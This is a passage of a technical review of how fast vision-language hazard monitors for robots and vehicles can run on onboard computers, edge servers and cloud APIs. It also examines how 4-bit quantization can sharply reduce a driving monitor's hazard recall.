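Text-only language models face the same limit. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to plan the work of a team of robots. They consider it small enough to be promising for onboard computers. At 16 bits per parameter, the model occupies about 8 GB, so an AGX Orin would need at least 39 ms per token. At that speed, a 300-token plan would take almost 12 seconds and a three-token verdict about 0.1 seconds.

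Reducing the number of image tokens shortens latency comparatively little. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *History-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Visual Token Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language Navigation*, ran a navigation model entirely on a Thor carried by a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The model took 1.43 seconds to choose four moves, and 1.25 seconds after they discarded at least half of the image tokens. On an RTX 4090, discarding 90% of the image tokens roughly halved the arithmetic but shortened the latency by only 8%. Such small savings are expected given the memory limit, because the GPU has to read the same weights however few tokens the image has.

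*ASENA* instead reduces the work per output token. A language model scores its whole vocabulary for every token it generates, and here the vocabulary had more than 150,000 entries. The navigation policy needs only movement tokens, so *ASENA* cuts the vocabulary to 768 entries. In a quantized version, this reduced the time to generate 32 tokens from 847 to 694 ms, a saving of about 5 ms per token. A monitor that outputs only "continue" or the number of a fallback could use an even smaller vocabulary, but it would save little time because its answers are so short.

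Output length also affects how predictable the latency is. When Xu and colleagues gave VLA-0 the same image repeatedly, 90% of its response times on Thor were within about 1% of each other. But when they ran the benchmark on 24 images from one task, response times varied by 12 to 122% in the four configurations whose output length depends on the scene. A firm cap on the length of a monitor's answers would remove much of this variation.

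### Sharing the computer with the robot's other software

Researchers usually time models under ideal conditions. *LoopQ* (2026) compares quantized policies by running each one alone on Thor's GPU, with the desktop software off, the clock speeds fixed and the fan at maximum. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) also fixes the clocks at the highest power setting, and its timings exclude preparing the images and copying them to the GPU. These conditions are suitable for comparing programs, but a monitor has to run alongside the policy it watches and the robot's mapping and obstacle-detection software.

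Memory is the first constraint. Pohland and colleagues measured a set of programs for a robot that moves around and handles objects, and found that the programs and operating system together need about 50 GB of memory. A 32 GB Orin can't hold that, even without a monitor. Loading each model only when the robot needs it would take many seconds.

Programs that share a GPU also slow each other down. Pohland and colleagues tested this on an A100, a data-centre GPU, by running π0.5 alongside a program that builds a map with labelled objects. When the two took turns on the GPU, π0.5's latency rose by 75%. When both could use it freely at the same time, π0.5's latency rose by 230%. Reserving 90% of the GPU's cores for π0.5 kept the increase to 3%, but the mapping program then needed 261% more time per image.

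A monitor could be in the position of either program. If the policy has priority and the monitor slows down as much as the mapping program did, a verdict that takes 0.25 seconds on an idle GPU would take 0.9 seconds. The reaction delay could then reach 1.8 seconds, and the indoor robot would need 3.3 m to stop instead of 1.3 m.

Giving the monitor priority can make the robot worse at its task. In another test by Pohland and colleagues, two robot arms controlled by π0.5 had to pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. They succeeded in 80% of attempts on Thor, where the policy took 144 ms, but in only 30% on Orin, where it took 440 ms. If a monitor increased the policy's latency on Thor by 230%, the policy would take about 475 ms, slightly longer than on Orin.

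These percentages may not apply to a Jetson, which has far less memory bandwidth than an A100. Dividing the cores might also work less well there, because a model that writes text can use much of the bandwidth with only a few cores. *LocalNav* provides the only figure from a robot's own computer. Its VLM could write 400 tokens in the 10 seconds available, but *LocalNav* planned for only 200 because the GPU also had to handle mapping, image segmentation and local path planning.

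An overloaded computer can have occasional long delays even when its average speed looks normal. Pohland and colleagues had a small wheeled robot turn a corner where they had placed an obstacle that was not on its map. The program that added new obstacles to the map was much lighter than a VLM. On the Orin Nano, it was about as fast on average as on the larger Jetsons, but its slowest updates took up to half a second. The robot avoided the obstacle in 70% of its runs with the Nano and in all of them with the larger boards.

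### Heat and battery life

A chip that overheats lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, which is called thermal throttling. In *LoopQ*, the fan kept Thor's chip at or below 56 °C, and no throttling occurred. Xu and colleagues limited the timed part of each run to 90 seconds, which gives the device little time to heat up. A robot that works for hours in a closed casing may not stay as cool. Because the speed of generating tokens depends on memory bandwidth, a one-third drop in the memory's clock speed would make each token take about 50% longer. A designer therefore needs timings taken inside the actual robot, after it has warmed up and with all its software running.

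The monitor also drains the battery that powers the motors. Pohland and colleagues estimated the effect for the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its battery holds 216 watt-hours, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. With a Raspberry Pi that only transmits data and draws about 6 watts, the battery would last 6 hours. They found that a large onboard GPU can drain it up to 160% faster, which would leave about 2.3 hours. Their smaller TurtleBot 4 has a 26 watt-hour battery, which Thor would empty in about 40 minutes at the low end of its power range, even if the robot stood still.

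A weaker computer doesn't necessarily use less energy. In tests by Pohland and colleagues, Thor drew only slightly more power than the AGX Orin and did considerably more work. Zhou and colleagues found that Thor used about 30% less energy than the Orin to run π0 because it finished much sooner. Intel's B60 was the cheapest of the five devices at $599 but used about five times as much energy as Thor.

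If the robot needs a large GPU for its policy anyway, the monitor adds only the energy for its own computations, which depends on how often it runs. A VLM that judges one frame after another keeps the GPU constantly busy. If a small detector decides when to call the VLM, as in Sinha and colleagues' design, the GPU can be idle for most of the trip. This saves energy but not memory, since the model has to stay loaded to answer quickly.

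## Is a remote server faster?

A remote server is usually faster than the robot's own computer if both run the same small model and the network is good. It is often slower if it runs a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the robot reaches through the model developer's application programming interface (API). People call both arrangements "the cloud", but the small model can answer in half a second, while the frontier model often takes ten seconds.

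Offloading (moving the computation to another machine) saves time only if the network delay, any queue at the server and the inference there take less time in total than onboard inference.

### The same model on a faster computer

*SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) compares the same VLM running on an onboard computer, an edge server and a cloud server. The team replayed video from a humanoid's camera and asked Qwen2.5-VL to choose forward, left, right or stop for each image, with an optional short reason. The onboard computer was a Jetson Orin NX, which is smaller than the AGX Orin. The edge server, a computer close to the robot, was connected through the team's own 5G test network. The cloud server was rented in Mumbai because the provider's Singapore site didn't have the type of GPU the team wanted.

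| Model | Orin NX | Edge server | Cloud server | Edge answers within 0.5 s | Cloud answers within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 16-bit | 4.65 s | 0.49 s | 0.56 s | 74% | 0.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, 4-bit | 5.20 s | 0.39 s | 0.53 s | 98% | 18% |
| 7 billion parameters, 16-bit | too large | 0.61 s | 0.64 s | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | too large | 0.40 s | 0.51 s | 99% | 33% |

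Every cloud answer arrived within one second. With the 16-bit 3-billion-parameter model, the indoor robot from the earlier sections would need about 14.5 m to stop if it relied on the Orin NX, 2.0 m with the edge server and 2.2 m with the cloud server. These distances assume that the monitor processes one frame at a time.

Most of the servers' advantage came from generating text faster. With that model, the first part of the answer appeared after 0.35 seconds on the Orin NX, 0.30 seconds from the cloud and 0.16 seconds from the edge server. A monitor that replies with one word needs little more than this first part, so the cloud server would be barely faster than the Orin NX, and the edge server would be about twice as fast instead of nine times.

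A stronger onboard computer also narrows the gap. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) timed four VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor and on two server GPUs reached over WiFi 7. Even with the network delay, the servers were up to about three times as fast. However, the team limited Thor to 70 watts, roughly half its maximum, so the difference may be smaller at full power. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives almost equal average delays for a navigation model, 196 ms on a remote server and 204 ms on Thor. The indoor robot moves about a centimetre in those 8 ms. The server's delay also varied more, with occasional spikes.

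A remote server can be faster or slower than onboard compute, depending on the network. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists calculated latencies for π0, based on the work of Jiang and colleagues. A data-centre GPU would need 3 ms for inference, and the total would be 8 ms over WiFi 7, 28 ms over 5G, 73 ms over 4G, and 273 ms over 4G to a slow cloud server. Thor would need 53 ms onboard, so the server is faster only if the network adds less than about 50 ms. If the monitor writes an explanation, the server can still be faster with far more network delay, because generating the text onboard may take several seconds.

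For the same reason, moving a server closer does little for a monitor that writes long answers. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid send images and questions to an 11-billion-parameter VLM. The answer took 1.60 seconds from a nearby edge server and 1.69 seconds from a commercial cloud service. The two services may have used different hardware, so the network may not fully explain the difference. On the edge server, generating up to 50 tokens accounted for over 85% of the delay, so eliminating network delay would have saved at most about a quarter of a second. A 2-billion-parameter model answered in less than half the cloud service's time, but its accuracy on a public set of questions about robot scenes was 28%, compared with 41% for the larger model.

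### What the network does to the robot's work

Small network delays matter most when the remote model controls the robot. In the tape-passing test, π0.5 succeeded in 80% of attempts on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA workstation near the robot. The success rate fell to 70% when Pohland and colleagues added a varying delay that averaged 10 ms in each direction. With a faster A100 GPU, it returned to 80%. In the test with the unmapped obstacle, the same delay reduced the wheeled robot's success rate from 100% to 80%. If Pohland and colleagues made twenty attempts per setting, as in their onboard tests, these drops represent two and four more failures.

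A monitor is less sensitive to such a delay because it does not have to supply the next movement. An extra 20 ms adds only a few centimetres to the indoor robot's stopping distance. The slowest answers matter more, and their delay depends partly on how many other devices use the network. Pohland and colleagues measured the round-trip time of an otherwise idle device on a Wi-Fi 6 network while other devices each sent 50 megabits per second, as much as their Stretch 3 robot sends. As they added devices, the average rose from a few milliseconds to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms.

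Sending fewer or smaller images uses less network capacity, but the monitor may then miss a hazard. The three cameras for π0.5 needed about 100 megabits per second of uncompressed-quality video. One image a second would suit many monitors, and at that rate the object-mapping program needed only 1.8 megabits per second. However, it found only 71% of the 59 objects it had found at 15 images a second. When it received 15 images a second at half the width and height, it found 85% of them. The program was mapping a room rather than recognising danger, but a monitor also needs fine detail to read a distant warning sign.

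### Several robots on one server

A robot uses its monitor's GPU only part of the time, so several robots can share one. Sharing suits VLMs because the GPU can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests. On an A100, Pohland and colleagues measured 1.22 seconds for one 32-token answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.37 seconds for a batch of four. Each of the four robots would get its answer sooner than from its own Thor, which takes about 1.7 seconds. If the server handled the requests one after another, the fourth robot would wait almost 4.9 seconds.

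Batching requests doesn't help if the GPU's arithmetic is already the limit. In *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip-industry publication SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) ran DreamZero on a B300, a large data-centre GPU. DreamZero is a 14-billion-parameter policy that predicts video of the near future to choose a robot's movements. Because a single request keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, they served the robots one at a time. Each answer covers the next 1.6 seconds of movement, and the robot stalls if the following answer takes longer than that. One GPU could serve seven robots, with 99% of answers arriving within 1.16 seconds. That time includes an assumed network delay of only 10 ms, so it doesn't account for the long delays of a crowded wireless network.

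Smaller models can serve larger fleets. Adamopoulos and colleagues served 64 robots with eight VLAs on four GPUs, and at least 98% of answers met their deadlines. That may be good enough for a factory's output, but at 98%, a monitor that requests two verdicts a second could receive a late one every 25 seconds on average.

A shared server may also be slowest in an emergency. Sinha and colleagues call the VLM only for unusual scenes, which normally lets many robots share a server. But if smoke spreads through a warehouse, many robots may call it at once. If 20 robots do so and the server processes four requests at a time, with each batch taking the 1.37 seconds measured on the A100, the last four robots would get their answers after 6.85 seconds. A fleet operator therefore has to plan the server's capacity for emergencies that affect many robots at once, as well as for average use.

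### Frontier models behind an API

With a frontier model, the operator controls neither the server nor the queue, and the model may reason at length before it answers. *LocalNav* measured 475 queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro that asked where a robot should search next for an object. Responses took 10.86 seconds on average (median 9.5 seconds, standard deviation 5.74 seconds). If a monitor had this average latency and judged one frame after another, the indoor robot could need 33 m to stop. A model running on an AGX Orin can generate roughly 400 tokens in ten seconds, so it can finish sooner if its answers are shorter, although they may be worse.

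Yu and colleagues tested real robots and used GPT-4o, through an API, to check whether the robots' actions had worked, a task close to monitoring. GPT-4o took 6.07 seconds on average. Qwen3-4B, which planned the robots' work, took 12.40 seconds on an AGX Orin and 4.18 seconds on a desktop GPU. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it shows that an API can be faster than a robot's onboard computer and slower than a desktop GPU.

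The slow answers also have different causes. GPT-4o's slowest response took 14.1 seconds, more than twice its average. The slowest response from Qwen3-4B, the local model, took 20.1 seconds on the Orin and 5.7 on the desktop card. Qwen3-4B wrote at a nearly constant speed on both machines, so its long delays came mostly from long answers, which a length limit would prevent. With an API, the network and the provider's queue could still cause delays even if answers were limited in length.

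Network delay can also lengthen a query by several times the delay itself. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) timed 60 GPT-4o queries from a ground robot on a wired connection, which took 3.64 seconds on average. Adding an artificial 200 ms round-trip delay, meant to imitate satellite internet or a relay network, raised the average to 4.90 seconds. The increase is about six times the added delay, probably because each query requires several exchanges between the robot and the server. A small local model took about as long as GPT-4o did on the wired connection, and its timing varied less.

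Two other robot studies had mixed results on whether a local model is faster. *HiMe* (2026) used VLMs to plan long household tasks. Its median planning time was 38.6 seconds with GPT-4o through the API and 6.8 seconds with a local 30-billion-parameter model. The two models' answers were about equally long. The slowest 1% of planning calls took more than 57 seconds with GPT-4o and more than 8.7 seconds with the local model. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), models chose where a drone should land in an emergency. GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average and a model on the local network took 8.6 seconds, but Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds through an API.

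| Study | Model behind an API | Latency | Local alternative | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LocalNav* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 s | 400 tokens on an AGX Orin | about 10 s |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6.1 s | Qwen3-4B on a desktop GPU | 4.2 s |
| *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* | GPT-4o | 3.6 s | small distilled model | within 0.2 s of GPT-4o |
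| *HiMe* | GPT-4o | 38.6 s (median) | Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.8 s (median) |
| *Drones that Think on their Feet* | GPT-5 | 25.8 s | InternVL 2.5 | 8.6 s |
| *Drones that Think on their Feet* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 s | InternVL 2.5 | 8.6 s |

GPT-4o's latency varies tenfold in this table. The prompts, answer lengths and connections all differed, so a designer can't rely on published figures for an API model and has to measure its latency with the monitor's own prompt, at different times of day. Newer models still have this problem. *DrivingBench* reports median delays of about 5 to 22 seconds for driving commands.

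Providers may also refuse requests when a customer sends too many. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models that command a humanoid obey safety rules. Its program retried these refused requests up to ten times, with increasing pauses and a cap of 60 seconds. That is sensible for a benchmark, but on a moving robot it could leave the monitor without a verdict for a minute even though the network is working.

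### What does waiting for a better answer buy?

Longer delays might be acceptable if slower models noticed hazards that faster ones missed. The harbour study by Christensen and colleagues tested this on 40 scenes from their research vessel's camera, ten each showing a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator had added the fires and signs. Each model judged every scene three times.

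A language model then compared each answer with a short description written by people. The resulting awareness score runs from 0 to 1, with half for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for proposing a suitable action. The table shows the models with the best combinations of speed and score. GPT-5 appears at different effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The last column gives the distance the vessel would cover while waiting for an answer at one knot, the study's speed for fallback manoeuvres.

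| Model | Latency | Awareness | Distance at one knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.830 | 3 m |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.1 s | 0.833 | 4 m |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 30.0 s | 0.866 | 15 m |
| GPT-5, high effort | 59.2 s | 0.866 | 30 m |

Waiting 24 seconds longer raised the score by 0.036, less than the margin of error of about 0.06 to 0.07 on each figure, and another 29 seconds did not raise it further. The choice of model mattered much more than the time it took. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.768 in 15.6 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.507 in 4.5 seconds. The grader was a version of GPT-5. It was not given the name of the company whose model wrote each answer, but it could still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

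The models failed most often on small, inconspicuous objects. Christensen and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers contained 64% of the answers about diver flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. Models often missed the object or took it for a buoy. Some of these answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator who read only the advice might not notice that the model had missed the hazard.

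Average scores may understate the value of waiting longer for an answer when the scene contains objects such as diver flags. For the sea trial, the team chose GPT-5 at medium effort because it had performed well on the diver-flag scenes. But more reasoning can't recover a detail that the image doesn't show clearly, so a better camera or a closer view might help more than another half-minute of computation.

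Understanding a scene was also easier than choosing what to do. In a second experiment, at least 11 people marked which of the numbered manoeuvres they considered acceptable in each scene. GPT-5 at low effort chose an acceptable one in 27 of the 40 scenes and took 16.1 seconds. At minimal effort it did so in 24 scenes and took 6.7 seconds. Holding position, which requires no model, was acceptable in 18 scenes. With so few scenes, the difference between 27 and 24 could be due to chance.

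The sea trial consisted of five runs with a diver flag. In each run, the team raised the alarm by hand, the model chose a manoeuvre, and a person on shore then took over with a joystick. All of these steps worked, but the model took about 30 seconds. The manoeuvre is meant to protect the vessel until a person takes control. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which people needed more than 20 seconds to do so. If the model takes 30 seconds, an attentive operator might therefore be in control before the manoeuvre begins, while a model that took 6 seconds would leave time for the manoeuvre to help.

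### The case for offloading and the case for staying onboard

Chiam and colleagues argue that robots with general skills will need models too large for any chip they can carry. Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of one B200, a data-centre GPU. Such a GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, whereas a humanoid normally draws a few hundred watts in total. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, a humanoid's 2 kilowatt-hour battery would last over an hour with a data-centre GPU on board, rather than the minutes they claim, but the weight and cooling would still rule the GPU out. A robot that offloads its reasoning can instead carry a 20 to 30 watt computer with a radio.

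They also expect sharing to save memory and advanced silicon, which are both scarce. They estimate that a shared GPU uses less memory per robot than onboard chips once it serves more than about five robots, and less silicon once it serves more than about seven. For a monitor, the saving depends on whether the robot needs a Thor anyway. If the robot's policy runs onboard, moving the monitor elsewhere frees memory and computing time, but the robot still needs the chip.

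They argue that slow planning can absorb network delay because the robot keeps following its latest plan until the next one arrives. This argument is weaker for a monitor. A plan to carry a box across a room usually remains valid for a few seconds, but a verdict that the room is safe doesn't account for smoke that appears afterwards. The robot can rely on an old verdict only if it could still stop or turn away when the new one arrives.

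Those who favour onboard computing put predictability first. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* accepts a slightly slower average from Thor in return for steadier timing. Poor network coverage is another reason to compute onboard. Yu and colleagues describe rescue robots in damaged buildings, where the connection to a central server may be intermittent. Chiam and colleagues also rule out cloud computing where connectivity is poor, and add that even a well-connected robot needs simple local controls in case the link fails.

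Privacy matters because a monitor may send pictures of homes, patients or factory equipment to another company all day. Ahmad and colleagues' edge server was only 5% faster than the cloud, but they still cite privacy as a reason to use one, since the raw video and sound don't have to travel to a distant data centre. An edge server can also run a larger model than the robot can. But someone has to install and maintain the server wherever the robots work, which is easier in a factory than in a private home or a disaster area.

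## What does quantization cost in missed hazards?

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which always saves memory and sometimes saves time. In one direct test on a driving monitor with 66 hazards, the 8-bit version missed one more hazard than the 16-bit version, while a 4-bit version missed 59. Many other 4-bit models lose only a point or two of accuracy, so a designer can't judge from the number of bits alone whether a monitor still works.

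### How to store a weight in 4 bits

An 8-bit code can take 256 values and a 4-bit code only 16. To fit weights into so few values, the software takes a group of weights and chooses a scaling factor that maps the largest weight to the largest code. It divides every weight in the group by this factor, rounds each result to the nearest allowed value, and stores the codes with the factor. Multiplying a code by the factor gives an approximation of the original weight.

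Suppose a group contains the weights 0.42, −0.07, 0.013 and −1.27. INT8 stores each weight as a whole number, here from −127 to 127, so the scaling factor is 1.27/127 = 0.01. The weight 0.013 is stored as 1 and decoded as 0.01. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, the factor is about 0.18, and both −0.07 and 0.013 round to zero. Because one large weight can cause smaller weights in its group to round to zero, 4-bit formats usually give each small block of weights its own factor.

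NF4 also spaces its 16 levels unevenly. They lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that the levels are fixed in advance, on the assumption that weights follow a bell curve, so the method needs no sample data. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. As *ScaleSweep* (2026) describes it, every 16 weights share an 8-bit factor and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one:

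weight ≈ code × block factor × matrix factor

The block factors raise storage to 4.5 bits per weight, or 3.9 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, but they are worth the space. *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed in several compact models when this kind of 4-bit number was used without scaling factors.

The table shows what each format returns for the example, ignoring the small error from rounding the factors themselves.

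| Original weight | INT8 | 4-bit whole numbers | NF4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| −0.07 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 0.013 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.27 | −1.27 | −1.27 | −1.27 | −1.27 |

### Why fewer bits can take longer

Storing weights in fewer bits speeds up decoding because the GPU has less data to read for each token. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collected public timings of mid-sized language models. With 4-bit weights, a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100 went from 46 to 98 tokens per second when it served one request at a time. Another model ran 37% faster with 4-bit weights when it served a single request, but only 2% faster when it served 256 at once, because arithmetic had become the limit.

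A monitor that answers in one word also gains little speed, since it spends most of its time processing the image and prompt in one parallel pass. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed OpenVLA-OFT, which generates eight movements in a single pass, on an RTX 4090. It took 140 ms at 16 bits, 153 ms with NF4 and 380 ms with a common 8-bit method. NF4 did cut memory use from 15.0 to 6.3 GiB.

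The extra time comes partly from conversion, because most GPUs can't compute with NF4 codes and the software has to expand them to 16 bits first. Qi, Jiang and Annavaram (2026), in *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference*, rewrote only this step and made whole models up to 1.54 times as fast. INT8 methods often round the activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) too, and must compute new scaling factors for them during every pass. NVFP4 avoids some of this extra work on NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs, which compute with it directly.

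Whether quantization speeds up a VLM on a robot's computer can depend on the software. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, used the 4-bit mode of BitsAndBytes, a popular library, on two Jetson Orin computers. Memory use fell by 22 to 48% in three small VLMs, but each token took 10 to 56% longer. Storing the image encoder in 8 bits caused a larger slowdown, raising one model's encoding time on the AGX Orin from 99 to 459 ms. *LocalNav* used a different 4-bit format and program on the same computer, and its speed rose from 18 to 40 tokens per second.

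### A driving monitor that stopped raising alarms

The 59 missed hazards come from a test by Runwal and colleagues, who proposed the VLM that checks the road once or twice a second. They ran Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model fine-tuned for robotics, on 224 practice clips for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. The model could answer only "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". The published counts add up to 246 judgements, possibly because the model judged some longer clips more than once.

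| Weights | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Harmless scenes passed | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 51 | 15 | 84 | 96 | 77.3% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| INT8 | 50 | 16 | 81 | 99 | 75.8% | 38.2% | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 7 | 59 | 18 | 162 | 10.6% | 28.0% | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

NF4 had the highest accuracy of the three versions because it rarely raised an alarm and 180 of the 246 scenes were harmless. A monitor that always answered "Normal" would have missed every hazard but scored 73.2%, higher than all three versions.

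Comparing alarm rates in hazardous and harmless scenes is more informative. The 16-bit model raised an alarm in 77% of the hazardous scenes and 47% of the harmless ones, so an alarm was some evidence of a hazard. NF4 raised one in 10.6% of the hazardous scenes and 10.0% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than choosing scenes at random. It saved 49 ms per verdict, which shortens the worst-case stopping distance by about 1.4 m for a car at 50 km/h whose monitor processes one window after another.

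On still images, NF4 caught slightly more road damage than INT8 but raised more false alarms. Runwal and colleagues used 2,162 photographs, 79% of which showed damaged roads, with a longer prompt that made the model reason before answering. NF4 caught 47.0% of the damage in 0.80 seconds per image, and INT8 caught 45.1% in 1.33 seconds. NF4 raised false alarms on 38% of the undamaged roads, compared with 33% for INT8. Averaging the success rates on damaged and undamaged roads puts INT8 slightly ahead, at 56.2% to 54.7%. The study has no 16-bit result for these images.

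Runwal and colleagues conclude that NF4 is usable for still images and unsafe for video. But the two tests also differed in the kind of hazard, the prompt and the length of the answer, so the lack of reasoning in the one-word video answers may have mattered as much as the video itself. A one-word verdict depends on which word the model assigns the higher probability. If the rounding errors consistently favoured "Normal", even small ones could flip many close decisions, which would fit the fall in alarms from 135 to 25. A lower alarm threshold might then recover some of the missed hazards, but the study did not try one. It also doesn't report how often each version answered "Unknown".

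### Did the monitor meet its targets?

The study reports a fiftyfold speed-up, from about 25 seconds to half a second, from combining NVFP4 with FlashAttention2. FlashAttention2 is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other, and it gives the same results up to rounding. The 16-bit version with FlashAttention2 already took 0.485 seconds, so quantization can't explain the speed-up. NF4 shortened that time by only 10%, and INT8 lengthened it.

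The tables contain no results for NVFP4, the format the study proposes, so its recall is unknown. NF4's collapse doesn't show that NVFP4 would fail too, since the two formats use different levels and scaling factors.

Runwal and colleagues also carried out a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard grades each possible failure from A to D, with the strictest requirements for D.

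| Failure | Grade | Target | 16-bit result on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm triggers the fail-safe system | B | Precision of at least 80%, repeated detections before acting | 37.8% |
| Monitor misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90%, a second means of detection | 77.3% |
| Verdict arrives late | B | At most 1 second, a timer that notices delays | 0.485 s |
| NF4 silently stops detecting hazards | D | No NF4 for video | Does not apply |

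The paper states that the system meets the precision target, with 82.8%, but misses the recall target by 13 points. The precision figure comes from NF4 on still images and the recall figure from 16-bit weights on video, so no single version achieved both figures. The 82.8% means little, because a monitor that raised an alarm for every photograph would have reached 79.3% precision.

Precision depends heavily on how common hazards are. They made up 27% of the video judgements but are much rarer on real roads. If they made up 1%, the 16-bit model's precision would fall to 1.6%. At one judgement a second, the model would raise a false alarm about every two seconds unless the system waited for repeated detections. A limit on false alarms per hour would be easier to apply to real driving.

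The latency target may also be harder to meet in a vehicle. All timings come from a desktop RTX 5090. Huang and Gao calculated that their lunar rover policy would take about three times as long per pass on a Jetson Thor as on a 5090. If that ratio held here, the 16-bit monitor would need about 1.5 seconds.

### Is the collapse typical of 4-bit models?

Cosmos-Reason1-7B is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, ran that base model in NF4, also on an RTX 5090, and it still worked. On 100 images that the model had described or answered questions about correctly, the NF4 version got three wrong after the images were blurred, and the 16-bit version got none wrong. The difference is too small to show much about the effect of blur, but the test makes it unlikely that NF4 always disables a model of this design.

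*Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small losses with two other 4-bit methods. Qwen2-VL-7B, from the previous generation of the same family, answered 83.0% of questions about images correctly at 16 bits and 82.2 to 82.5% at 4 bits. A second model, Idefics3-8B, lost one to two percentage points at 4 bits and up to 15 at 3 bits.

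Quantization affected the reliability of Idefics3's confidence more than its accuracy. Kurz and colleagues measured the share of questions a model could answer while staying silent when unsure and keeping its errors to 1%. For Idefics3, this share was 24% at 16 bits and 16–18% at 4 bits. A monitor that uses a confidence threshold therefore needs a new one after quantization.

A model can fail severely when a sensitive part of it loses precision. Xu, Jin and colleagues quantized OpenVLA-OFT to 3 bits, and its success on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 92.5% to 8.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from one output layer with 28,672 of the model's more than 7 billion weights. Keeping only that layer at its original precision restored success to 93.5%. At 4 bits the problem was much smaller, and success ranged from 82.0% to 96.0% across the four sets of tasks.

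The precision of the activations also matters. When Xu, Jin and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits without calibration, three of four policies failed every task. Calibration, which uses sample data to adjust the scaling, raised success on one set of tasks from 0 to 91.5% for π0.5, but to no more than 9.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. It reduced the success of π0, the one policy that had still worked, from 61.0% to 10.5% or less. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had more success on real robots in *FoldQuantVLA*. Their policy completed 80.0% of 80 attempts with weights and activations in 4 bits. Using 8 bits for selected layers raised this to 92.5% and added only 1 ms on an Orin.

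Image encoders are also sensitive to quantization. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization affects them unpredictably, and the most accurate one tested lost over 17% of its accuracy. Runwal and colleagues describe a design that leaves the encoder at higher precision, so encoder damage probably didn't cause the collapse they reported.

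General tests can miss losses from quantization that matter for safety. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models on medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, kept more of its multiple-choice accuracy at 4 bits than the other models did on one exam, but it had the largest drop in how often it refused harmful requests. Refusing a request is a different task from noticing a hazard, but both can depend on close decisions that an exam score doesn't measure.

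Further training can recover some of the accuracy lost to quantization. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) trained NVFP4 models, including VLMs, to match the outputs of their full-precision originals, which brought them back to nearly the same accuracy. This makes NVFP4 a reasonable candidate for a monitor, but its recall on hazards still needs testing.

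### Other ways to save time

A designer can also give the model less to read or let it write less. The measured costs vary widely:

| Change | Effect on time or length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (*LocalNav*) | 18 → 40 tokens per second | Success 35.5% → 34.5% |
| Training that rewards short answers (*LocalNav*) | 424 → 165 tokens | Success 37.4% → 35.5% |
| Training on shortened examples (*LocalNav*) | 487 → 168 tokens | Success 35.2% → 31.0% |
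| Discarding 90% of image tokens (Wang and colleagues) | 231 → 213 ms | Success 55.7% → 47.6% |
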